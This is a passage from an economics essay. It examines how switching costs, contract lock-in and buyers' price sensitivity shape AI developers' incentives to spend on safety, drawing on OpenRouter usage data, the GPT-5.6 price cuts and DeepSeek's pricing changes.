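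## The view that lock-in decides who can apply pressure

Both views described so far assume that customers can leave. A third view, based on the economic theory of switching costs, starts from customers who can't easily leave. That theory is mainly about prices, and applying it to safety leads to two opposed conclusions. Lock-in could protect a developer from customers who want more safety, or from rivals who spend less on it.

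### A discount first, a higher price later

The simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer has two identical sellers, one buyer and two periods. Serving the buyer costs c1 in the first period and c2 in the second, and switching sellers between periods costs the buyer s. The sellers set their prices at the start of each period and cannot commit to second-period prices in the first. The buyer values the service enough to pay even the higher of the two prices.

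In the second period, the seller that lost the first contract offers to serve the buyer at cost, c2. The current seller can charge just under c2 + s, because the buyer would have to pay s on top of the rival's price to switch, so it makes a profit of about s. Both sellers anticipate this profit, so in the first period they undercut each other until the price is c1 − s, where the early loss cancels out the later profit.

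Take a company whose AI use costs either of two suppliers $600,000 a year to serve, with a switching cost of $120,000.

| Switching cost | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| $120,000 | $480,000 | $720,000 | $1,200,000 |

The buyer pays the same total either way. Both suppliers would charge the same in the second year, so the buyer can take the cheaper first offer without planning ahead.

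Farrell and Klemperer warn that markets rarely work this well. Sellers don't always pass later profits on to buyers as early discounts, and buyers may use too much of the service while it is cheap and too little afterwards. On balance, they think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) suggests one reason. Buyers who expect to move to a better deal later don't look hard for the best deal at the start, so sellers have less need to offer one. But Pearcy (2016), in *Bargains Followed by Bargains*, shows that switching costs can make a market more competitive if sellers must charge old and new customers the same price and new customers keep arriving.

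AI developers charge small customers the published price but negotiate with large ones, which lets them offer a new customer a better deal than an existing one. Because token prices have been falling, an existing customer may get a smaller price cut than a newcomer, or lose a discount, without ever seeing its price rise.

### Before signing and at renewal

In the example, each supplier is willing to give up $120,000 to win the contract. The buyer could ask for some of that value in safety measures instead, such as independent test results or prompt notice of security incidents. A year later, the supplier has much less reason to agree. Safety information is also most useful before the first purchase, since a buyer that learns of a weakness afterwards has to pay switching costs to act on it.

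Recent negotiations fit this pattern, although the concessions were on price and service. 智东西's *曝OpenAI拿下超6.7亿年单* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, describes a bank that had only begun to consider trying Claude when OpenAI offered it twice as many ChatGPT accounts for the same annual fee. Anthropic has similarly courted a very large customer. Constantin's *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (2026) reports that the discount extends to state, local and tribal governments.

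Renewal gives the buyer another chance to bargain. According to 智东西, the coding platform Replit bought mainly from Anthropic and had planned to continue, but Anthropic wanted a larger spending commitment before it would extend the existing discount. OpenAI offered more than 30% off and won a contract worth over $100 million a year. Anthropic acted much as the model predicts a current supplier will, but Replit's switching cost was too low for this to succeed, and Replit changed the necessary code within hours. Palazzolo, in *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, describes many large customers renegotiating their annual contracts with developers.

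A customer whose usage grows quickly may have to renegotiate early. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch*, explains that Anthropic's large customers typically get about 15% off until they reach the usage limit in their contract. They must then agree a new contract or pay the list price, which is about 18% more than they were paying. OpenAI gives customers the rest of that month and the next to negotiate. A company that has just lost its discount is poorly placed to hold out for better safety terms, unless it has a second supplier ready.

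Between these moments, a contract can keep a buyer in place. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. But Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has increasingly offered discounts for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend that can't be cancelled. Customers who sign one must pay the minimum even if they move all their work elsewhere. *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Anthropic reserves its steepest discounts for customers who can prove that they spend a set share of their AI budget with it. This discourages customers from building up a second supplier.

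A buyer can protect itself by writing safety terms into the contract while it still has bargaining power. For instance, a clause could cancel the minimum spend if the developer weakened a named safeguard. The buyer would still pay for the technical work of moving, but not for a service it had stopped using.

### Lock-in as a shield against customers

The pessimistic conclusion is that a developer with locked-in customers can neglect safety. It makes safety promises while competing for contracts, then cuts its testing or loosens its policies once customers have built their products around its models. Customers can complain, but the developer knows they will stay because leaving would cost more than the lost safety is worth to them. As they add staff and internal tools, the cost of moving rises, so the developer can neglect safety a little more each year.

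A supplier can reduce safety only so far before a locked-in customer has reason to leave. Suppose a company renews at $660,000 while a rival offers $600,000. Over the next year, leaving would save the company $60,000 but cost it $120,000. The supplier could therefore remove safety worth up to $60,000 to this customer and still keep the account. A supplier already charging $720,000 has no such room, because its price exceeds the rival's by the full switching cost.

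A supplier that can change its price will usually profit more by keeping safety that the customer values. Suppose protection from leaks and hijacking costs the supplier $40,000 a year for this account and is worth $60,000 to the customer. The supplier could save $40,000 by dropping the protection, but it could earn $60,000 by keeping it and raising the price. Now suppose a safeguard against criminal misuse also costs $40,000 but is worth only $6,000 to the customer. The supplier would gain by dropping it, even if the customer could leave for free, because it would save $40,000 and need to cut its price by only $6,000. In that case, the supplier drops the safeguard because the customer places little value on it, not because the customer is locked in.

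Lock-in does more damage when the contract fixes the price but sets no safety terms. The supplier then can't charge more for good protection, but it can save $40,000 by weakening it, and the customer can't respond until renewal. Lock-in also does more damage when the customer can't tell that the protection has changed.

The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if some customers would leave over safety but can't. One example would be a company that valued the misuse safeguard at $50,000 a year, perhaps because its employees cared about the issue. If its supplier dropped the safeguard and a rival offered it at the same price, the company would switch if switching were free, but not if it cost $120,000. It is unclear how many such companies exist. Anthropic kept growing after it loosened its pause pledge, but this would show lock-in only if customers disliked the change and felt unable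 to leave, and they may not have cared.

The need to win new customers also gives existing ones some protection. A developer can negotiate a separate price with each company, but its policy on testing or pausing development applies to all of them, so weakening it may put off buyers who have not yet signed. This protection matters most while the market is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its revenue a year earlier, but the company expects growth to slow. Farrell and Klemperer find that when a seller must charge everyone the same price, having a large customer base makes it care relatively more about profiting from existing customers than about winning new ones. A developer in that position may likewise start to give less weight to new customers when it sets its safety policy.

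### Lock-in as a shelter from cheaper rivals

On the optimistic view, switching costs give a developer that pays for safety time and money, because they make it harder for cheaper rivals to lure away its locked-in customers. Those customers also expect to stay for years, so they have good reason to ask about the developer's testing and press it to improve. The parents in Hirschman's example who could not leave the local school had the same reason to attend its meetings.

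Investors already count on the commercial part of this argument. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value within six to 12 months, whereas switching costs last. It cites Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which customers have built into their systems for testing and releasing software and for complying with regulations. Replit's quick departure suggests that some coding customers can leave more easily.

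With a single existing customer, switching costs can let a careful developer maintain a safeguard at a profit. Suppose supplier A maintains the $40,000 misuse safeguard, which raises its cost to $640,000 a year, while several rivals without it have costs of $600,000. The customer values the safeguard at $6,000. If switching were free, A could charge at most $606,000 and would lose $34,000 a year. With a switching cost of $120,000, A can charge an existing customer up to $726,000 and make $86,000 after paying for the safeguard.

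But A first has to win the customer. Its rivals also expect to profit in the second year, so they offer the first year at $480,000, and A can charge no more than $486,000.

| Supplier A | Year 1 | Year 2 | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price it can charge | $486,000 | $726,000 | $1,212,000 |
| Cost, including the safeguard | $640,000 | $640,000 | $1,280,000 |
| Profit or loss | −$154,000 | $86,000 | −$68,000 |

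Over the two years, A loses $68,000, the same as if switching were free. Lock-in only moves the loss to the first year. Lock-in can help A pay for safety if A won its customers before the rivals arrived, or if competition for new customers is weaker than in this simple example, as Farrell and Klemperer think it often is. A better AI model would also help, but A could charge more for that even without lock-in.

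Even a developer that earns a protected profit need not spend it on safety. Parekh cites a report that Anthropic told a business partner its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was about 75% on existing models. Kahn puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure to develop future models at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 60% of its revenue. Some of that work may make models safer, but the same budget also pays for making them more capable. Anthropic has also committed at least $475 billion to future computing purchases and will owe much of that even if its customers use little, which puts pressure on it to keep growing.

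Anthropic's legal form gives it more freedom than most companies to spend profits on safety. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A developer with similar profits but no such purpose could pay them all to its shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can generally elect a majority of its board. These arrangements don't require Anthropic to spend a set amount on safety. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, and he regards the trust as a good governance body but not a safety body. Anthropic did later unilaterally delay training its next model.

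The argument about voice depends on the customer's size. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue from January to September 2026, an average of more than $1.6 billion each. If one of them cut its use by a tenth, Anthropic would lose about $160 million over nine months, so such a customer can apply pressure without leaving. Whether it would do so to benefit strangers is less clear. Parekh names Meta and the coding company Cursor among Anthropic's biggest customers, and both compete with Anthropic.

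### When the supplier ends or changes the service

Suppliers can also withdraw service from customers. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the government had ordered the company that afternoon to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and that it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It considered the weakness minor and, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026), called the order disproportionate. Other Claude models stayed available, but companies that had built on these two had no time to prepare.

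Developers sometimes cut off a customer for their own reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic restricted direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was then expected to buy. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI providers have already used their control over access*, treats this as the clearest case of a supplier using access against a competitor. Although Anthropic was not punishing a complaint, a company that could not survive a week without its supplier may hesitate to start a dispute over safety.

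Retiring an old model is more routine and can strengthen the customer's position. Suppose $90,000 of a company's $120,000 switching cost is for rewriting and retesting its instructions. If its supplier retires the model, the company may have to do most of that work anyway to use the replacement, so moving to a rival costs perhaps $30,000 more than staying. A company that knows the retirement date can negotiate beforehand for safety terms along with a lower price. Complaints can also work. After users objected to the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days.

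A developer can also make its service more expensive or less suitable without changing its list price, as Anthropic did with its newer tokenizer and its data retention rules for Fable.

Companies that worry about losing access have a reason to keep a second supplier ready, whatever they think about safety. Having one ready also strengthens any later threat to leave over safety. These companies could instead turn to open-weight models, which no developer can switch off. But the developer of an open-weight model can't fix the safeguards in copies that customers have already downloaded, or cut off a customer who misuses the model.

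## How strongly buyers respond to price

How much business a developer loses when it raises prices to pay for safety work depends on its buyers' price elasticity, which economists have only recently begun to estimate for language models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) called the response to price perhaps the most obvious open question about this market and explained that answering it would require price changes within a single model. Such changes are rare. In data from Demirer and colleagues, providers of closed models changed a price in only 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models. Researchers have therefore relied on less direct comparisons, nearly all using data from OpenRouter, which publishes the number of tokens each model processes.

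### Sellers of the same model

Several companies often sell the same open-weight model at different prices on the same day, and Demirer and colleagues used these differences to estimate the price elasticity of demand. Each of their 32,539 observations records how many tokens one provider processed for one model on one day. They also knew each provider's price, its speed, its delay before the first token and the longest prompt it accepts. They estimated how the logarithm of tokens changes with the logarithm of price, which gives the elasticity.

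Their simplest calculation compares all models and sellers on the same day and gives an elasticity of 0.55. This is probably too low, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. To correct for this, the researchers added a fixed effect for each model, a separate baseline that accounts for everything constant about the model, including its quality. The calculation then compares more and less expensive sellers of the same model, and the elasticity rises to 1.08.

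A cheap seller might also be good in ways the data do not record. The researchers' preferred estimate therefore gives each seller of each model its own baseline. It also gives each model a separate baseline for each day, so that a surge of interest in a model does not look like a response to price. The estimate then measures the effect of changes such as one seller cutting its price on a Tuesday while its rivals do not. The resulting elasticity is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about 0.7 and 1.5.

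An elasticity near one is surprisingly low for sellers of the same model, because a slightly cheaper seller would take nearly all the business if buyers thought the sellers were interchangeable. But *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that the same model can differ in speed, reliability and answer quality between sellers. More expensive sellers were consistently faster, but buyers could not tell from the price whether a seller's answers were good enough for a particular task. A buyer may therefore have good reason to stay with a more expensive seller.

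Some of the measured response to price may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from buyers. Customers can let OpenRouter choose the provider, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that price affects its software's choice.

The elasticity of 1.11 also does not show how many customers would leave a developer that is careful about safety for a cheaper, less careful one, because a buyer who moves between two sellers of a DeepSeek model still relies on the same developer's training and testing. Demirer and colleagues called their elasticities preliminary, and the abstract of the version they published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 omits them but keeps the finding about the prices of open and closed models.

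### Cheap open models that buyers pass up

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models in December 2025 and found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models of the same measured ability. They measured ability with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and adjusted for other features such as maximum prompt length. The gap ranged from about 85% to 91%, depending on which features they included.

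Closed models nevertheless kept most of the business. Open models' share of OpenRouter tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. (The paper's introduction puts the share below 30% throughout, which does not match its own detailed figures.)

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models had about 80% of tokens and more than 95% of revenue on OpenRouter, at about six times the price of open models. Their average lead on benchmarks was only about 10%, and open models typically caught up with the best closed ones within three to six months. In some cases, users chose a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored higher. Moving that work to the better open models would have cut average prices by over 70%. Extrapolated to the whole market, the savings for 2025 would be about $24.8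 billion, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion under other estimates of market size.

These buyers were not necessarily making a mistake, because benchmarks may miss differences that matter in real work. Nagle and Yue also suggest switching costs, brand trust and reluctance to use foreign models, but they could not tell which explanation mattered most. Closed models can also keep customers when closed rivals are cheaper. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Yet Fradkin found that Claude remained the most popular model in two leading coding apps.

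The price gap suggests that models are not yet commodities. If buyers chose mainly on price and benchmark scores, an 87% discount should have given open models a much larger market share. Buyers evidently pay for something else, which could include a reputation for safety, but the figures would be the same if they were paying for familiarity or better customer support.

Many buyers also spend their savings from falling prices on better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed fairly stable during 2025, although the price of a given level of ability fell steeply. Over the year, the median ability of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on the Artificial Analysis index.

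### Comparing different models

The lowest estimate of price sensitivity comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The study plotted each model's total use against the average price users paid for it, and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. It described demand as "relatively price-inelastic", meaning that use changes proportionally less than price.

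This comparison does not adjust for quality. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash but was still used about 50% more. Claude was better at some kinds of work, and the trendline does not separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of price. Aubakirova and colleagues make no claim about cause and effect, so their figure should not be used to predict what would happen if a developer changed its price.

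Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared the market shares of 261 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to May 2026. They adjusted for quality by allowing for ability, speed and several other features, and found an elasticity of about 0.7. They had hoped to use DeepSeek's arrival in January 2025 as a sudden change in relative prices, but other developers' posted prices barely moved. The same calculation gave similar results for other eight-week periods, when nothing comparable had happened. They therefore treat 0.7 as a comparison between more expensive and cheaper models rather than a measured response to a price change.

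There is good reason to think this figure is too low. If elasticity were below one, a developer could raise its price and earn more revenue while serving fewer tokens, which would reduce its computing costs. A profit-maximising developer would therefore keep raising its price until buyers became more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues note that their estimate would be too low if expensive models had advantages that their data missed. When they used only price changes within the same version, they estimated an elasticity of 0.36, but there were too few changes to rule out zero.

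Buyers also respond slowly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about a third of the response to a change in the available models happens within three weeks, and about two thirds within two months. A study that follows buyers for only a few days or weeks may miss much of their eventual response.

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026) dealt with the shortage of price changes by combining models into 20 groups, such as one developer's flagship models or its budget models. A group's average price changes when the developer adds a model or users shift between models. Lisk estimated an elasticity of 0.78, assuming that the whole market, including AI use outside OpenRouter, was twice the size of OpenRouter's traffic. The estimate was 1.10 if the market was one and a half times the size of that traffic.

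Lisk's findings about which models customers switch to depend less on that assumption. A 10% price rise for one group of closed models increased the use of another closed group by about 1.3% on average, but that of an open group by less than 0.1%. A closed developer that raised its prices to pay for safety would therefore lose customers mainly to other closed developers. Whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic match one another's spending on safety may matter more to each of them than the much lower prices of open models.

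### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In summer 2026, OpenAI made unusually large price cuts on two new closed models and left the price of a third unchanged. It had announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes in June. Willison quotes prices per million input tokens of $5 for Sol, the most capable, $2.50 for Terra and $1 for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that all three models launched on its platform on 9 July, and that a promotion halved the prices of Terra and Luna from 27 July until 14 August.

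On 30 July OpenAI also cut its own list prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the input price fell 20% to $2 for Terra and 80% to 20 cents for Luna. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* attributes the cuts to lower running costs. With the promotion on top, OpenRouter's customers paid 60% less than the launch price for Terra and 90% less for Luna.

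For price changes this large, the elasticity is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old use, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of old to new price. Terra's daily use rose 5.6 times, and its old price was 2.5 times the new one:

ln(5.6) / ln(2.5) = 1.72 / 0.92 ≈ 1.9.

Luna's use rose 13.8 times and its old price was ten times the new one, which gives an elasticity of about 1.1.

| Model | Input price at launch | Input price from 30 July, with the promotion | Daily use compared with before | Implied elasticity |
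|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | $2.50 | $1.00 | 5.6 times | 1.9 |
| Luna | $1.00 | $0.10 | 13.8 times | 1.1 |
| Sol | $5.00 | $5.00 | 1.1 times | none (no price change) |

Both elasticities are above one, so customers spent more on each model despite the lower price. Spending rose about 2.2 times on Terra and about 1.4 times on Luna. The "Jevons paradox" in OpenRouter's title is the idea that making a resource cheaper or more efficient to use can increase its total consumption. The calculation uses the full discounts for the whole period, although customers got only 50% off for the first three days. Adjusting for this and for the growth in Sol's use changes the elasticities only slightly, to about 1.8 for Terra and 1.2 for Luna.

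Sol provides the best evidence that price caused much of the increase. It launched on the same day as the other two models, but its use rose by only 11% while its price stayed the same. When Sol received a 50% discount on 17 August, its use jumped immediately. The comparison is imperfect because some Sol users may have moved to the discounted models, which would have held down its growth.

Terra and Luna were also only 18 days old when the promotion began, and companies were still deciding whether to use them. Zhang and colleagues found that a new leading model's share of use within an app typically peaks after about four weeks, so both models might have grown considerably in early August without a discount. The promotion also gave customers a reason to notice them.

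The end of the promotion shows how much these other influences matter. The prices of Terra and Luna doubled, although OpenAI's list-price cuts remained. Over the next six days, the two models' combined daily use was 1.38 times its average during the promotion. Applied to this change, the same formula would imply that customers buy more when the price rises. OpenRouter said on social media that the increase came "mostly thanks to a few whales", or very large customers. Of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the promotion, about 32% were still using them, and 18% were using them at least as much as before. A few large customers who increased their use after testing the models could easily outweigh thousands who left when the price rose.

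The discounts shifted business between developers. Terra and Luna's share of all OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. About three quarters of that gain came from other developers, whose share fell by 5.3 percentage points, while the share of OpenAI's other models fell by 1.9. Most of those other developers, except Anthropic, still processed more tokens than before because total use was growing. Some of the extra use of Terra and Luna was probably work that customers would not have done at the old prices.

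An earlier giveaway had a similar effect. In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that was free in the popular coding app Roo Code. Within a week it had a very large share of OpenRouter's traffic, but Demirer and colleagues found no visible change in the use of Claude Sonnet 4, then perhaps the leading coding model. So a much cheaper rival can grow quickly without taking much existing work from a developer that charges more.

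### What a price rise for safety would cost

Suppose a developer adds a safeguard that costs 10% of its price per token, and raises that price by 10% to cover it. Suppose also that buyers place no value on the safeguard and rivals change nothing. The developer still earns the same margin on each token, so its profit from serving customers falls by the same percentage as usage. Usage would fall by about 6% with an elasticity of 0.7, and by about 17% with an elasticity of 1.9.

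| Source | What it compares | Elasticity | Use lost after a 10% price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, without adjusting for quality | 0.05–0.07 | 0.5–0.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same model before and after a price change | 0.36 | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models, adjusting for quality | 0.7 | 6% |
| Lisk | Groups of one developer's models | 0.78 | 7% |
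| Demirer and colleagues | Sellers of the same open model | 1.11 | 10% |
| OpenRouter | Luna before and during its discount | 1.1 | 10% |
| OpenRouter | Terra before and during its discount | 1.9 | 17% |

For a closed developer considering such a price rise, the most relevant figures are probably those from Zhang and colleagues' adjusted comparison, Lisk's groups and the GPT-5.6 discounts. The first two may be too low because expensive models have advantages that aren't measured in the data. The discount figures may be too high because they include some of the growth of new models. A loss of 6% to 17% is therefore a reasonable range for OpenRouter's customers. The loss could be smaller for a modest price rise, since a customer may switch models to save 60% but not consider a 10% saving worth the effort of testing another model.

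The developer would also lose less if its rivals had to add the same safeguard. Demirer and colleagues point out that demand for AI as a whole responds less to price than demand for one seller's version of a model, because one seller's customers can switch to another.

Delaying a release for safety testing may lose a developer more business than a moderate price rise would. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in ability multiplies a model's share by about 15. The average ability of the models in use rose by roughly one standard deviation a year in most kinds of work, so a developer whose model fell one month further behind would lose about a fifth of its share. At Zhang and colleagues' estimate of elasticity, a price rise of about 40% would have the same effect. If the true elasticity were 1.9, a rise of about 13% would be enough.

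How strongly buyers respond to a model's ability depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found the strongest response in programming and almost none in trivia. A developer that spent an extra month on testing would therefore lose much more business among coding customers than among those with simple tasks. Buyers with simple tasks may choose the cheapest adequate model. Demirer and colleagues found that translation users paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens in late 2025, while users working on search engine optimisation paid $1.40.

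### How far OpenRouter's customers resemble large companies

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. About half of the use that it classifies is programming. Its customers are mostly app developers, many of them at young companies, who have chosen a service that lets them switch models by editing one line of code. The data leave out ChatGPT and other consumer products, as well as companies that buy directly from model developers under negotiated contracts. Fradkin adds that some popular apps, such as Cursor, do not appear to use OpenRouter.

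Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and model ability. A large company may respond less because of its switching costs and any minimum spend in its contract. Aubakirova and colleagues write that large companies will pay high prices for their most important tasks. But they infer this from the heavy use of expensive models on OpenRouter, and acknowledge that their data mostly excludes use within large companies.

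Very large AI bills could have the opposite effect. With the $120,000 switching cost from earlier examples and a rival that is 10% cheaper, a company that spends $100,000 a year on AI would need 12 years to recover the cost of moving. One that spends $12 million a year would need less than six weeks. Zhang and colleagues similarly expect high-volume customers to recover the cost of integrating a new model within weeks, while small ones may never do so. Replit's move to OpenAI fits this pattern. OpenRouter's elasticities therefore probably overstate how strongly an ordinary company with a contract responds to price, but not necessarily how strongly the biggest spenders do.

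Cloud companies could test this with records they already have. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) shows that Amazon matched OpenAI's list-price cuts on the same day, with 80% off Luna, 20% off Terra and no change for Sol. OpenRouter's 50% promotion did not apply to Amazon's customers, who include large companies. Amazon could compare each customer's use of the three models before and after 30 July, and check whether customers with a minimum spend responded less than those who pay as they go. It would need to use the prices customers actually paid, since a negotiated discount might not have changed with the list price.

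Spending records are easier to obtain but less useful. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) covers more than 70,000 US businesses and can show which developers they pay. But if a developer cuts its price by 20% and a customer uses 25% more, the customer's bill stays the same, so the response can't be seen without token counts.

A developer could measure price sensitivity most clearly by randomly assigning customers different discounts at contract renewal, then tracking their use for several months. Random assignment would separate the effect of price from the growth of new models, and several months would give companies time to test alternatives and move their work.

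## What buyers did when DeepSeek and its rivals cut prices

The nearest substitute for such an experiment is the series of large price changes that began with DeepSeek in January 2025. These changes affected far more buyers than the one promotion on OpenRouter, but they are harder to interpret because prices, models and the supply of computing power often changed together.

### R1 and the first price shock

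On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. DeepSeek (2025) priced it at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, and described its performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* also describes the two models as level on benchmarks. OpenAI was charging $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 21 cents with o1 and less than one cent with R1.

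A week later, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17% in a day, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at $1.10 and $4.40. It had announced the model in December, so the release was not simply a reply to DeepSeek. In June it cut the price of its larger o3 model by 80%.

DeepSeek then raised its own prices. TechNode's *DeepSeek V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates* (2025) reports that the launch discount on V3, the company's general-purpose model, ended on 8 February. The input price roughly doubled to $0.27 and the output price quadrupled to $1.09. According to Epoch AI, R1 and V3 have the same architecture, yet R1's output price was eight times V3's promotional price and twice V3's regular price. DeepSeek was therefore setting prices partly by what it thought buyers would pay.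 It more than halved its prices in September 2025, when it released the experimental model V3.2-Exp.

### Attention came before use

Buyers did not switch straight to the cheapest model after R1 made headlines. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 50% in early 2025, after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost over five times as much per input token as R1. DeepSeek's share peaked at 20% in the middle of the year, months after technology stocks fell and after V3's price had risen. By then Google led with just over 40%.

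Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter tokens rose to 45% by August. Demirer and colleagues link this rise to better models from DeepSeek, Meta and the French developer Mistral, which had narrowed the gap in ability with closed models at a lower cost. They attribute the share's fall to 25% by December to popular closed models such as xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Because Grok was free in Roo Code, the fall is not evidence that buyers had lost interest in low prices. Total use was also growing quickly, so open models could lose share without losing customers.

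Few models stayed among the most used for long. None of the top ten in December 2025 had existed in February. A developer that won buyers with one cheap release had to win many of them again a few months later.

Buyers paid for more capable models for some kinds of work than for others. In late 2025, the models people used for programming averaged 0.51 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 0.32 for translation. Programmers moved to each new Claude model as soon as it appeared, while people using models for trivia or marketing had not yet moved to the latest version of their preferred Gemini model. The best model available scored above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens went to models scoring 0.6 or less. Demirer and colleagues found that buyers on Microsoft Azure, who are probably more established companies, also made little use of the strongest models.

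Buyers might also reject DeepSeek because it is Chinese or because of its security test results, and either reason would hold down its market share whatever it charged.

### A permanent discount that lasted 12 weeks

DeepSeek released previews of V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash in April 2026. V4-Pro cost $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. According to Digital Pakistan's *DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped 75% price cut permanently*, which relays a Reuters report, DeepSeek blamed the high price on a shortage of powerful computers. The company expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's new AI systems became widely available in the second half of the year.

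The price fell much sooner. The Next Web (2026) reported a 75% promotional discount on 27 April, days after the launch. Zhang reports in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* that DeepSeek announced on 22 May that it would keep the discount permanently, leaving the price at $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output. DeepSeek did not confirm whether a better supply of Huawei chips had made this possible.

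In early August DeepSeek warned customers of a substantial price increase, as TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026) reports. It then introduced peak and off-peak rates from 16 August, alongside the official release of V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026). Caixin's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) lists the new peak prices. The largest increase was for cached input, which matters most to coding agents. An agent works through a task in many steps and resends the whole conversation at each one, so most of its input comes from the cache.

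The last column below gives the cost of one such step, with 95,000 cached tokens, 5,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| V4-Pro price per million tokens | Cached input | New input | Output | One agent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch in April 2026 | $0.0145 | $1.74 | $3.48 | 1.4 cents |
| With the discount | $0.0036 | $0.435 | $0.87 | 0.3 cents |
| Off-peak from 16 August | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 | 0.7 cents |
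| Peak from 16 August | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 | 1.5 cents |

At peak times, the step costs over four times as much as it did with the discount and slightly more than it did at launch. Peak hours run from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. In New York in August, that is late evening and the early hours of the morning, so an American company working office hours pays the off-peak price, which is about double the discounted price. Even at peak times, V4-Pro remained much cheaper than Claude Opus 5, which cost nearly 10 cents for the same step.

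DeepSeek said it raised prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, adds that the company was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a new reason to care about profit. Caixin calls the increase a break from the long price war among Chinese developers. A seller that is short of computing capacity gains little from attracting more customers at its busiest hours, which limits how much business a cheap rival can take from a careful developer. Buyers could get around the increase, however, because V4-Pro is an open-weight model and other inference providers can set their own prices for it.

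Cheap rivals may also save on research. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of training its models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek has not responded in detail, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek made its 75% discount permanent. The AI price war just escalated*. If the accusation is right, DeepSeek could charge less partly because a more expensive competitor had paid for some of the research.

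### Rising bills and the 2026 price war

DeepSeek's spring discount came when many companies were alarmed by their AI bills. In April 2026 Willison wrote that heavy users were using about ten times as many tokens as six months earlier, before coding agents became popular. That month GitHub stopped accepting new individual customers for its coding assistant Copilot, tightened usage limits, and restricted Claude Opus 4.7 to subscribers paying $39 a month.

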